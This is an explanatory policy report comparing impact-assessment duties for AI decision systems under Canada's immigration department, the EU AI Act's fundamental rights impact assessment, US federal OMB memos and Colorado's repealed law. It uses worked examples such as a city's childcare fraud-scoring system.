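### What the assessments leave out

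Immigration lawyers have found the assessments useful. One of them, William Tao, told Kaye he was surprised when IRCC published an extra analysis of a tool that sorts young people's work permit applications. Lawyers had requested such documents before, with little success. The analysis showed that an applicant's travel history, country of origin and medical requests affected how the tool categorised the application. It also compared effects by gender and age, which shows the value of publishing the evidence behind a score as well as the completed form.

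Benoit Deshaies, who co-wrote the third review, acknowledged to Kaye that the assessments varied in quality, though he thought they had improved. IT departments had often completed the early ones without knowing enough about the law or effects on society. He and his colleague Dawn Hall recommended teams that also included lawyers and experts in the service itself. This should help, because predicting how a delayed visa will affect a family is harder for software engineers than counting a system's data sources.

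*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines a Level II assessment of such a visa system. IRCC uses the system to sort, by complexity, applications from people abroad who want to visit Canada. The system can automatically find some applicants eligible, but an officer still screens them for other problems, such as security concerns, and makes the final decision. Officers decide every refusal. They do not learn the system's sorting rules or see its analysis, so that neither influences their decisions.

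Das and colleagues counted 65 risk questions in the assessment, only nine of which called for a long written answer. The assessment contains little about which features the system uses, how it defines complexity or how the sorting affects the outcome. It mentions records of bias testing and data quality, often with a note that they are not public. IRCC rated the effect on applicants' rights as "little to no impact", mainly because the system automates only positive findings.

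That reasoning is incomplete because people in the slower group may wait longer if simple applications move faster, and a visa that arrives after a wedding or a birth is of little use. Das and colleagues compared the assessment with 3,227 posts from online forums about Canadian immigration. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her, but Canada had already refused them visas once, and she feared that another refusal would hurt their future chances. Others compared waiting times to guess when they would hear back, or tried to work out how much money an applicant needed to show.

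The posts can't establish how much harm the system caused. Only about 5 per cent were in the three groups of discussions specifically about temporary visas, and people who post on such forums aren't a representative sample of applicants. The waits and refusals could also have come from staff shortages, officers' judgements or immigration policy. But the posts do provide a list of effects that IRCC could have measured, such as how long each group of applicants waited before and after the system arrived.

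IRCC consulted more widely than the employment department had. Das and colleagues mention consultations with academics, the federal privacy commissioner and immigration lawyers, but not with applicants. Canada's National Research Council carried out the expert review, which concentrated on the model. The reviewers praised IRCC's use of a decision tree because people can follow its rules, but recommended experimenting with more complex methods. IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. The reviewers could test how well the model predicted officers' decisions, but an assessment of its impact also needs evidence about the applicants who were still waiting for a decision.

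## The European Union's fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU's AI Act divides the work of assessing a system and its effects on people between two organisations, whereas a Canadian department answers questions about both on a single form. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks, and Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first using the system. The FRIA covers the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including privacy, equal treatment, education and access to a court.

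Suppose a city pays a childcare allowance to 20,000 families and buys a system that scores how likely each claim is to be fraudulent. The city plans to suspend payments each year to the 400 families with the highest scores while staff check their documents. The company that built the system is the provider, and the city is the deployer.

### What the provider and the city each have to do

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, describes the two duties. Under Article 9, the provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life cycle and look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The company selling the fraud system might measure how often the system flags honest families, check whether it flags some groups more than others, and then change the training data or add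 safeguards.

Mantelero points out that Article 9 requires the provider to reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level, but Article 27 contains no such test. The city has to describe the risks to families without any rule about how much risk is too much.

| | Article 9 | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Provider of any high-risk system | Certain deployers, mainly public bodies |
| **When** | Throughout the life cycle | Before first use, with updates |
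| **Subject** | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Risks of harm to the people affected in one setting |
| **Test for going ahead** | Residual risk must be acceptable | None |
| **Check** | Usually the provider's own | Deployer notifies a regulator of the results |

European standards bodies are writing the details of Article 9. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft standard on risk management covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and explicitly addresses vulnerable people. Providers don't have to follow the finished standards, but regulators will presume that those who do are complying with the Act. Most of these providers can also check their own compliance, so much of the protection for rights will depend on how fully the standard covers them.

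A provider can't foresee everything a deployer will do. It may know the system's error rate, but not that a city using the system stops payments before checking a claim, or that many parents there struggle to read the city's letters. Article 13 therefore requires providers to give deployers information about accuracy, performance for particular groups and foreseeable misuse. FRA recommends that deployers check whether they have received all of this information.

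According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a deployer also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own brand on someone else's system, substantially modifies the system or puts it to a high-risk use. If the city adapted an ordinary office assistant to judge claims, it would probably have to do the work required by both articles.

### Who must carry out a FRIA

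Article 27 of the EU AI Act applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, such as education or housing. It covers their use of the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes biometrics, education, employment, public benefits, law enforcement, migration and justice. Any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, must also do a FRIA. The rule on credit exempts systems that detect financial fraud, but the rule on public benefits does not, so the city could not rely on that exemption.

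Critical infrastructure is exempt. A public water company would not need a FRIA for a safety system that controls its pumps, even though a failure could affect a whole town. The duty also doesn't cover products such as machinery that are high-risk under the EU's product safety laws rather than under Annex III.

Article 27 also does not apply to most private employers. A ministry that bought the hiring tool from the earlier example would have to assess the tool's effect on returning carers, but a supermarket chain using the same tool would not. The tool's provider would have duties under Article 9 in both cases.

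Some systems avoid both assessments through what lawyers call the filter. A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The provider makes that judgement. FRA gives the example of software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help determine their country of origin. A provider might call this preparation for an official's decision, but if the software is wrong and the official doesn't notice, the person could lose their right to asylum.

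The boundary is unclear in practice. Some of the people FRA interviewed worked with the same system but disagreed about whether it was high-risk. FRA also cites a 2023 study of more than 100 business systems, which classed 18 per cent as high-risk and could not classify 40 per cent. Legislators added the filter after that study, so the proportions may have changed.

### The contents of Article 27(1)

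A FRIA has six parts. With invented entries for the city, they are:

- **How the deployer will use the system.** It scores every claim once a month, and the city suspends payments to the families with the highest scores.
- **For how long and how often.** The city has a three-year contract and expects 400 suspensions a year.
- **Who is likely to be affected in that setting.** The parents are affected, and so are their children and the nurseries waiting for fees.
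- **The specific risks of harm to those people.** An honest family could lose its nursery place because the city stopped its allowance.
- **How people will oversee the system.** A caseworker reviews each high score before the city suspends a payment.
- **What the deployer will do if the harm happens.** A family can complain to a named official, who can restore the allowance the same day.

None of these parts concerns benefits. The opening of Article 27 refers to the system's "impact" on rights, which could be good or bad, but the list mentions only "specific risks of harm". The city could describe the savings it hopes for as part of the system's purpose, but it would not have to measure them or consider alternatives to the system.

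The EU's best-known AI impact assessment, the FRIA, is therefore a search for harm, which is how the Bipartisan Policy Center described a risk assessment. This fits Mantelero's view that the law does not separate impact assessments from risk assessments. The other half of the Center's description still applies, since a deployer can't complete a FRIA without asking for whom the system could fail.

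The list also leaves out the comparison with existing practice. If caseworkers had been suspending 500 families a year on a hunch, the new system might spare some honest parents. The wording of Article 27 would allow the city to report 400 suspensions without saying whether it had previously suspended 500 families a year or none.

Another weakness is that the last part covers what to do after a risk has materialised. A good complaints procedure would help a family recover its money, but preventing the wrongful suspension would be better. Only the part on human oversight is directly about prevention, and FRA warns that people overseeing an AI system may rely on it too much or miss its mistakes.

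### Notification, updates and data protection

When the city finishes its FRIA, it must send the results, on an official template, to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Article 27 allows an exemption if the authority has let the system onto the market early for exceptional reasons, such as public security. The city does not have to wait for approval. The text of Article 27 also imposes no further duty if the results are bad. By contrast, a high risk in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) can require consulting a regulator, and a high score in Canada brings extra safeguards.

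According to FRA, a summary of a public agency's findings also goes into a public EU database, unless the system is for law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control. People affected by decisions in those areas often have the most to lose and the least chance of finding out how an authority reached its decision.

The duty applies to a system's first use. In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. A second city using the same fraud software could save time by relying on the first city's assessment, but that assessment would miss the main harm if only the second city suspended payments immediately. Deployers must update their information when they consider that any of the six parts has changed or gone out of date. Article 27 sets no schedule for reviews, so a deployer that doesn't watch for changes might never review its assessment.

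Many deployers will have to do a DPIA for the same system because it processes personal data. Under the Act's 2024 wording, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* reproduces, a FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA where the two overlap. The 2026 amendment lets a deployer refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA, and requires the official template to allow for this.

Combining the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) with the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) can avoid a lot of duplication. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form from a Catalan network for data protection officers, has staff describe the project and its AI system once, then decide whether they need each assessment.

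But copying from a DPIA can also carry over its gaps. In May 2026 guidance reported in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), Mantelero argues that DPIAs are supposed to cover all fundamental rights but in practice pay little attention to most of them. Assessors explain their decisions in data protection terms, which "largely obscures" their reasoning about other rights. The city's DPIA might treat a wrongful suspension as a problem of inaccurate data and propose correcting the family's record, which would not address the month in which the family had no money for childcare.

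### Why gains to many do not cancel a violation

The city expects the system to recover €3 million a year and to let staff pay other families a week sooner. Tests suggest that 300 of the 400 suspended families would be honest, and that honest families with a foreign-born parent would be three times as likely as other honest families to lose their payments. An economist might value the harm of each wrongful suspension at €2,000, counting missed fees, debt and distress. The total harm would then be €600,000, far below the benefit.

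Mantelero distinguishes this kind of risk-benefit calculation from a rights-based assessment, in which the city can't offset harm to one family with benefits to others. Each family has its own right to equal treatment. If the city stops a family's allowance because of where a parent was born, it has discriminated against that family whether it saves €3 million or €30 million, and the family gets nothing from other people's faster payments. A judge hearing the case would examine how the city treated that family. FRA notes that only courts can decide whether someone has violated a right, so the assessor's job is to identify where a system might interfere with one.

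Benefits still matter, because most rights can be limited. The Charter allows the law to restrict them for a genuine public purpose, such as preventing fraud, or to protect other people's rights, as long as the restriction is necessary and proportionate and leaves the core of the right intact. The last question in FRA's outline for assessing AI is whether the risks that remain after mitigation are acceptable, given the system's benefits and any ways to reach the same goal without AI.

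Before the city can rely on the €3 million, it must ask whether it needs to suspend payments at all. It could keep paying while staff check the claims, then recover the money from anyone who cheated. A careful cost-benefit analysis would also consider that option, but would reject it if it cost more than the harm it prevented. If continuing to pay would lose €1 million to fraudsters who disappear, and suspending honest families' payments would cost €600,000, suspension looks €400,000 cheaper. Under a proportionality test, the city would still have to show that this saving justifies leaving 300 honest families without their allowance. It would also have to justify the difference between families with and without foreign-born parents, and saving money would be a poor justification for that.

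Some rights allow no such justification. The Charter's ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment is absolute. If a faulty language test led officials to send a refugee back to be tortured, faster decisions for thousands of other applicants would not justify the harm.

Refusing to use a system can also affect people's rights. If manual checks make poor families wait four months for their first payment, a faster system could protect them. A rights-based assessor can account for this by comparing the effects on rights with and without the system. Article 27 doesn't require this comparison, which is different from weighing a family's loss against the city's budget.

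Another objection is that "proportionate" is so vague that a city could approve almost anything. FRA's outline has no scale for deciding when benefits are sufficient, but it does make the city state its purpose, consider less harmful methods and give reasons that a regulator or court can later examine. A FRIA may take some of this reasoning from the DPIA, since data protection law requires an organisation to assess whether its use of personal data is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. DPD en xarxa's form has a section for this assessment.

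### Rating each right on its own

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) provides a method for doing this. The note is for researchers who apply for EU funding and the ethics experts who review their proposals. It includes a questionnaire for each group and an annex that applies the method to a concrete scenario step by step. The introduction describes the method as aligned with the AI Act, but the note is not official guidance on the Act. According to Rijo, reviewers should ask for an assessment if a proposal needs one but doesn't include it.

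Assessors begin by planning the work and identifying the rights at stake. To help them, another annex gives examples of how AI can affect rights from 35 articles of the Charter. For consumer protection, for instance, it lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Assessors then rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right as low, medium, high or very high. Likelihood depends on how probable the harm is and how many people it could reach, while severity depends on how bad the harm would be and how hard it would be to put right.

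The city's assessors might reach these ratings:

| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-discrimination** | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| **Data protection** | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| **Effective remedy** | Low | Low | Low |
| **Freedom of expression** | Low | Low | Low |

Mantelero's method doesn't turn the ratings into numbers or average them across rights. If the city counted low as one and very high as four, the overall column would add up to eight and average two, or "medium". A manager who saw only that average would not know that the system was likely to discriminate. The city could also lower the average by adding more rights that the system barely affects. Because the ratings stay separate, the city has to deal with the discrimination however well the system does on the other rights.

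Separate ratings also show when a mitigation protects one right but weakens another. Suppose the city removes parents' birthplaces from the data and keeps paying families while it checks their claims. The rating for non-discrimination might fall to medium. But to confirm that the bias has gone, staff would have to collect information about parents' origins, which could raise the data protection rating to high. An average of the ratings might hardly change, which would hide the new data protection problem.

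Because likelihood partly depends on how many people a harm could reach, a serious harm to three families could be rated lower than the same harm to 300. A small minority might therefore get less attention, even though nobody is offsetting their losses against other people's gains.

Other methods rely more on numbers. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* presents FRIAct, which combines severity and probability into a numerical score for each right. Scores make it easier to compare systems or track one over time, but a busy organisation may be tempted to add up the scores for different rights.

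The Catalan data protection authority has released a free program that can help with the procedure. Deployers use it to rate four indicators of risk for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The city's staff would still have to know which rights to enter.

### What organisations were doing before the duty

FRA published evidence on that problem on 4 December 2025. Its researchers carried out 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, covering asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. They also spoke to 18 members of the public. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly considered data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias.

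Interviewees often missed the rights closest to their own work. None in education mentioned the right to education, none in employment mentioned the freedom to choose an occupation, and none in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence or the right to a defence. Software that underestimates a child's reading ability could lead a school to put the child in a class that is too easy, and a data protection check would not reveal the problem.

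Some organisations assumed that their systems respected people's rights. One user of an asylum research tool called this an "unspoken" premise of the work. An employer had measured bias by gender and age, but its findings led to no new process, measure or policy. One provider told FRA that customers had not shown enough interest in fundamental rights for it to develop internal guidelines. If deployers start requesting information for their FRIAs, providers will have less commercial reason to neglect the subject.

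Interviewees relied heavily on human oversight to prevent harm, and FRA found few measures that anyone had shown to work. But a city caseworker who knows that the system has flagged a family as suspicious may look harder for mistakes in the family's papers. The city could test for this by giving caseworkers the same files with and without the scores and comparing their decisions.

Testing for bias was difficult even for organisations that wanted to do it. They often lacked data on characteristics such as ethnicity and were unsure whether the law let them collect it. One provider of recruitment software used nationality as a substitute for ethnicity but admitted that it was a poor one. The results also depended on which measure of bias was used. One deployer remarked that with ten other measures "you can tell 10 different stories".

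An expert whose organisation assesses AI systems described a questionnaire covering 50 rights. Assessors first ask what the system does and where it is used, then drop the rights that seem irrelevant. This speeds up the work, but FRA's other interviews show the danger of dropping rights too early. For example, staff who have never thought about the right to education might drop it when assessing a school's reading software.

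These findings come from a small sample interviewed between summer 2024 and early 2025, long before the new duties applied. They show how unprepared organisations were, but not how well Article 27 will work. Encouragingly, interviewees were more aware of discrimination than those in a similar FRA study in 2020, and several expected the Act to improve AI products and make competition fairer. Many wanted a template or questionnaire, but respondents in law enforcement disagreed about whether they needed a fundamental rights assessment.

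### The delay and the draft template

Deployers such as cities and banks were originally due to start doing FRIAs on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the deadline for most Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as Mills reports. When the original date arrived, the European Commission's AI Office had not yet published a draft of the template it has to supply for deployers to submit.

The delay will leave people without this protection for another 16 months. FRA's director, Sirpa Rautio, had urged organisations to start preparing regardless of any change to the timetable. She welcomed simpler regulation, "but not at the expense of fundamental rights", according to FRA's press release.

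The draft template finally appeared on 16 November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that the template's questions follow the structure of Article 27(1). They cover, in order, the deployer's use of the system, the affected people, possible harms, oversight and complaints. A separate explanatory notice covers which deployers need a FRIA, when they should do it and how it relates to the provider's duties. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and the Commission plans to put an automated version online.

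Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The Commission also invited deployers to apply by 4 December to try the template on one of their own systems. If too many apply, it intends to choose a balanced range of uses, organisations and countries. These trials could show whether staff understand the questions. To judge the quality of the answers, the Commission would need to compare them with what experts or affected people find in the same systems.

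ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, had asked for a public consultation on the template, and the Commission has met that request. ENNHRI also called it essential to involve outside groups in each assessment, but the Act doesn't go that far. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, an explanatory passage in the Act, states that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected people, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. The city could ask parents how quickly they would lose a nursery place after a missed payment, or it could complete the form without speaking to any of them.

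### Could the FRIA become paperwork?

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights say there is a strong temptation to treat the FRIA as a checklist. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) calls this "inherently dangerous" and says the assessment must inform the decision whether to deploy a system rather than justify it afterwards. The guide is written mainly for public authorities, divides the work into five phases and includes a questionnaire.

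The timing of the FRIA will probably matter more than the number of questions in it. Article 27 requires the city to finish the assessment before first using the system, but by then the city may already have committed to that system. A Canadian department may be in the same position when it publishes its final assessment. A city that did its FRIA before choosing a supplier could demand a different system or decide not to buy one.

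Existing methods offer some remedies. CECU (2025), a Spanish consumer organisation, compared several and praised the Dutch government's method for encouraging reflection among people from different disciplines, but thought it needed a facilitator to avoid superficial answers. The Council of Europe's method includes an option to stop the project. An earlier draft method led by ECNL requires a team from several disciplines to justify every risk rating and mitigation in writing, which would make it harder for the city to call a risk "low" without evidence.

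These safeguards take time, and some deployers already feel overburdened. One interviewee from the public benefits sector told FRA that they were "somewhat drowning" in well-meaning guidelines and regulations. The 2026 amendment and the online tool address this burden. They will save effort where a DPIA already contains the facts needed, but also make it easier to assemble a FRIA from old text.

One argument for the duty is that even a basic question can be valuable if nobody would otherwise ask it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and used a system that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. An expert interviewed by FRA said that nobody seemed to have asked whether this violated fundamental rights. The expert thought that officials would probably have decided against the system if they had asked. That is a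 guess, and it assumes that whoever noticed the problem would have had the authority to stop the system.

FRA's main answer to the paperwork problem is independent oversight. Under Article 77 of the Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documents they need for their work, and can sometimes ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of a system. An equality body that received complaints from foreign-born parents could use these powers to compare the city's FRIA with the system's actual pattern of suspensions. But FRA found in 2024 that some data protection authorities were already short of resources, partly because of new duties under laws such as the AI Act.

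## United States: federal agency assessments and Colorado's repealed mandate

Before a US federal agency uses AI for certain important decisions, it must document the expected benefits and costs as well as the possible harm, and an official must sign to accept the risk. A European city, by contrast, can complete its fundamental rights impact assessment without measuring the expected benefits. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required private companies to complete yearly impact assessments, but repealed it before it took effect.

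The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, sets the federal rules. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo OMB's director issued in April 2025, contains the current version. The memo, known as M-25-21, replaced one from the Biden administration.

### What a federal assessment contains

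M-25-21 requires an impact assessment for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memo presumes that some uses are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, forecasting crime, judging benefit claims and screening job applicants. An official can rebut the presumption in writing. Intelligence agencies are exempt from these rules, and the memo does not cover national security systems.

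Suppose a federal agency wants the hiring tool from the earlier example. The tool would cut wrong decisions from 800 to 500 a year, but raise those about returning carers from 40 to 100. The agency would have to document seven items:

| Item | What the agency documents | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose and benefit** | What the AI is for and how it compares with the existing process | 300 fewer wrong decisions a year |
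| **Data and model** | Where the data came from and whether they suit the purpose | Records of employees with unbroken careers |
| **Potential impacts** | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, the effects of using or not using AI, and planned mitigations | 60 more wrong decisions about returning carers, so a recruiter will read every application with a career gap |
| **Reassessment** | When staff will repeat the assessment, and what they will do after a significant change | Every year, and whenever the vendor retrains the model |
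| **Costs** | Direct costs and any expected savings | $150,000 a year for the licence |
| **Independent review** | Concerns raised by someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system | The reviewer wants separate error rates for women |
| **Risk acceptance** | The signature of the official who accepts the risk | The head of personnel signs |

The agency must also consider the effects of not using AI, so it could record that its recruiters would make 300 more mistakes a year without the tool.

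The item on impacts is narrower than it looks because it singles out privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Federal discrimination law does not protect carers as a group, so an agency that compared error rates only for legally protected groups might find a small difference between men and women but miss that the tool worked poorly for people with career gaps.

The reviewer's comments must reach the official who accepts the risk. That official can't later claim that nobody raised the problem, but can still approve the tool over the reviewer's objections.

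The memo also requires agencies to test high-impact systems before deployment, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. Besides trying to foresee harm, agencies must, where appropriate, let people appeal decisions and give feedback.

### How the 2025 memo differs from the 2024 one

The earlier memo, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), barred agencies from using an AI system unless its expected benefits "meaningfully" outweighed its potential risks. A reviewer from outside the development team had to check this too. M-25-21 drops the requirement that benefits outweigh risks. An agency now records the benefits and harms, and an official decides whether to accept the risk. Agencies must still stop using a high-impact system if they can't properly mitigate its risks.

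The old test might not have protected the returning carers, since an agency could have weighed other applicants' gains against the carers' losses. Other parts of the 2024 memo might have helped them more. Agencies had to document who would be most affected, pay particular attention to underserved communities, and examine how a system could fail, both on its own and when people used it. The 2025 list of assessment items contains none of these requirements, so an agency can complete it without considering whether the system could fail anyone outside the protected groups.

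The 2025 assessment is broader in other respects. It adds a separate item for costs, covers the effects of not using AI and identifies who accepted the risk. The 2024 memo called for a comparison with alternatives mainly where an agency couldn't measure the benefits, but the 2025 memo calls for comparing benefits in general with those of existing processes.

M-25-21 also exempts pilot programmes of limited scale and duration if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies should still apply the safeguards to pilots where practicable and let people opt out when possible. The 2024 memo encouraged pilots, but its exemptions covered only evaluating products for purchase and controlled testing.

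Much of the older policy survived the change of president. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both memos to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the Trump administration kept the chief AI officers, governance boards and public inventories of AI uses.

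### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had already postponed most of this work once. The 2024 memo gave them until December 1 of that year to put the safeguards in place. According to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, agencies had identified 227 uses of AI that affected people's rights or safety by mid-December, and 206 of these (91 per cent) had an extension of up to a year. The impact assessment was one of the three requirements that agencies most often asked to postpone.

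M-25-21 set a new deadline of April 3, 2026. After that, agencies had to stop using any high-impact system without the required safeguards, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. The officer can grant one only after a written risk assessment, on the grounds that meeting a requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

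Outsiders have little besides the public inventory to show whether an agency has done an assessment, because M-25-21 requires agencies to document their assessments but doesn't require them to publish them. A blank field in the inventory doesn't prove that the agency failed to do one. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies answer a multiple-choice question about whether they have completed an impact assessment and describe the potential impacts in their own words, but only for high-impact systems that are fully deployed. The question about expected benefits is in the general part of the form, so the inventory may describe a system's purpose and whom it helps without mentioning the people it could harm.

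Around the deadline, a news site asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very uneven progress:

- **Veterans Affairs** completed the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include software that helps to review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others to "retired" or "pre-deployment", which exempted them.
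- **Labor** reported one high-impact use and said it had paused or discontinued anything that didn't meet the standards.
- **NASA** said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.
- **Energy** reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were Microsoft Copilot tools, as not high-impact.
- **Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services** had posted no update.

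Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy had one, which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the department didn't class the tool as high-impact. Agencies may have needed few waivers because they found the rules manageable, or because they reclassified systems or moved them back to pilots, which removes the need for a waiver.

In January 2026, FedScoop reported that immigration officers at the Department of Homeland Security were using a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify while their agency was still working on its impact assessment and had yet to identify the app's potential impacts. The assessment therefore could not inform the agency's decision to start using the app.

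Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, three months late, and filled in most of the safeguard fields. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that some entries had become less informative. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted what it had written about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader, operational since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard fields, which had all read "in-progress".

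ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely a noncitizen was to abscond. The only explanation FedScoop gives is an outside expert's guess that the score hadn't helped as intended, so it is unclear whether an impact assessment led to the decision.

### When AI only advises

Whether a federal agency has to do an assessment often depends on whether the AI is the "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the 207 that agencies had flagged for their effects on rights or safety, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

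The phrase was already in the 2024 memo's instructions. But according to Brookings, agencies at that time had to report uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, which covers many systems that only advise. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies placed 110 uses in a new category for AI that they presumed to be high-impact but then determined was not. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process.

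In late August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies on how to apply M-25-21. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM considers most AI for evaluating applicants not to be high-impact. OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work supplies a separate justification for the decision. OPM wanted to encourage agencies it thought were being too cautious.

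Under this reading, an agency could use the hiring tool without an impact assessment if its recruiters actually reviewed each application. But if a proper review takes ten minutes, reviewing 10,000 applications would take about 1,670 hours, and the tool would save little time. If recruiters save time by spending only one minute on each application, they are probably relying on the tool's ranking. By OPM's reasoning, the tool would then be a principal basis for the decision, and the agency would need an assessment.

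Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said OPM's guidance was generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. But he worried that AI could summarise applicants and recommend whom to hire without any of the required safeguards. Both he and OPM pointed out that classifying a tool as high-impact doesn't prohibit its use.

### What Colorado would have required

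Colorado's SB 24-205, which the governor signed in May 2024, would have applied to companies that used AI as a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care and other important services. It would have required these deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability.

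The law kept risk management and impact assessment separate, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does. A deployer first needed a risk management programme, which set out the principles, processes and staff it would use to find and reduce discrimination. The law cited ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework as benchmarks for the programme. The deployer then had to assess each high-risk system at least once a year, and within 90 days of any intentional and substantial change. Each assessment had to contain, as far as the deployer could reasonably know:

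- the system's purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits
- any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken to mitigate them
- the kinds of data the system uses and the outputs it produces
- the kinds of data the deployer used to customise the system, if it did so
- the measures used to evaluate performance, and the system's known limitations
- how the deployer tells people about the system
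- how the deployer monitors and oversees the system after launch.

Benefits appeared only in the first item, and the law did not require a deployer to prove them or weigh them against anything. The main analysis of harm covered only discrimination. If an insurer's software wrongly refused one in five claims from every group, the insurer would have had to mention the poor performance in its assessment but could truthfully have reported no discrimination. Colorado's impact assessment was therefore a risk assessment for discrimination, with a description of the system attached.

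Deployers would not have had to publish the assessments, but the state's attorney general could have asked for them. Companies with fewer than 50 employees could have skipped the assessments under certain conditions, such as not having trained the system on their own data.

### Delay, a lawsuit and repeal

When Governor Jared Polis signed the law, he wrote that he was worried about its effect on innovation and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes in the spring of 2025, and in August they postponed the start to 30 June 2026.

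In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to challenge SB 24-205. On 14 May Colorado replaced that law with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law removed Colorado's assessment duty, whereas the EU had only postponed its own. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement was still on hold in October, when neither Colorado law was in effect. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, wrote in late November that the January date still applied and described the new law as narrower than the old one.

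The new law covers "automated decision-making technology" that processes personal data and materially influences an important decision about someone. 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news report, summarises its main duties. They look like this beside the old ones:

| Duty of the deployer | SB 24-205 (never took effect) | SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk management programme** | Yes | No |
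| **Yearly impact assessment** | Yes | No |
| **Notice before the decision** | Yes | Yes |
| **Explanation of an unfavourable decision** | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| **Chance to correct wrong data** | Yes | Yes |
| **Human review** | On appeal, if technically feasible | "Meaningful" review and reconsideration on request |

Most of the rights in the new law were already in the old one. The legislature added a firm deadline for explanations, but otherwise it mainly removed the duty to look for harm in advance.

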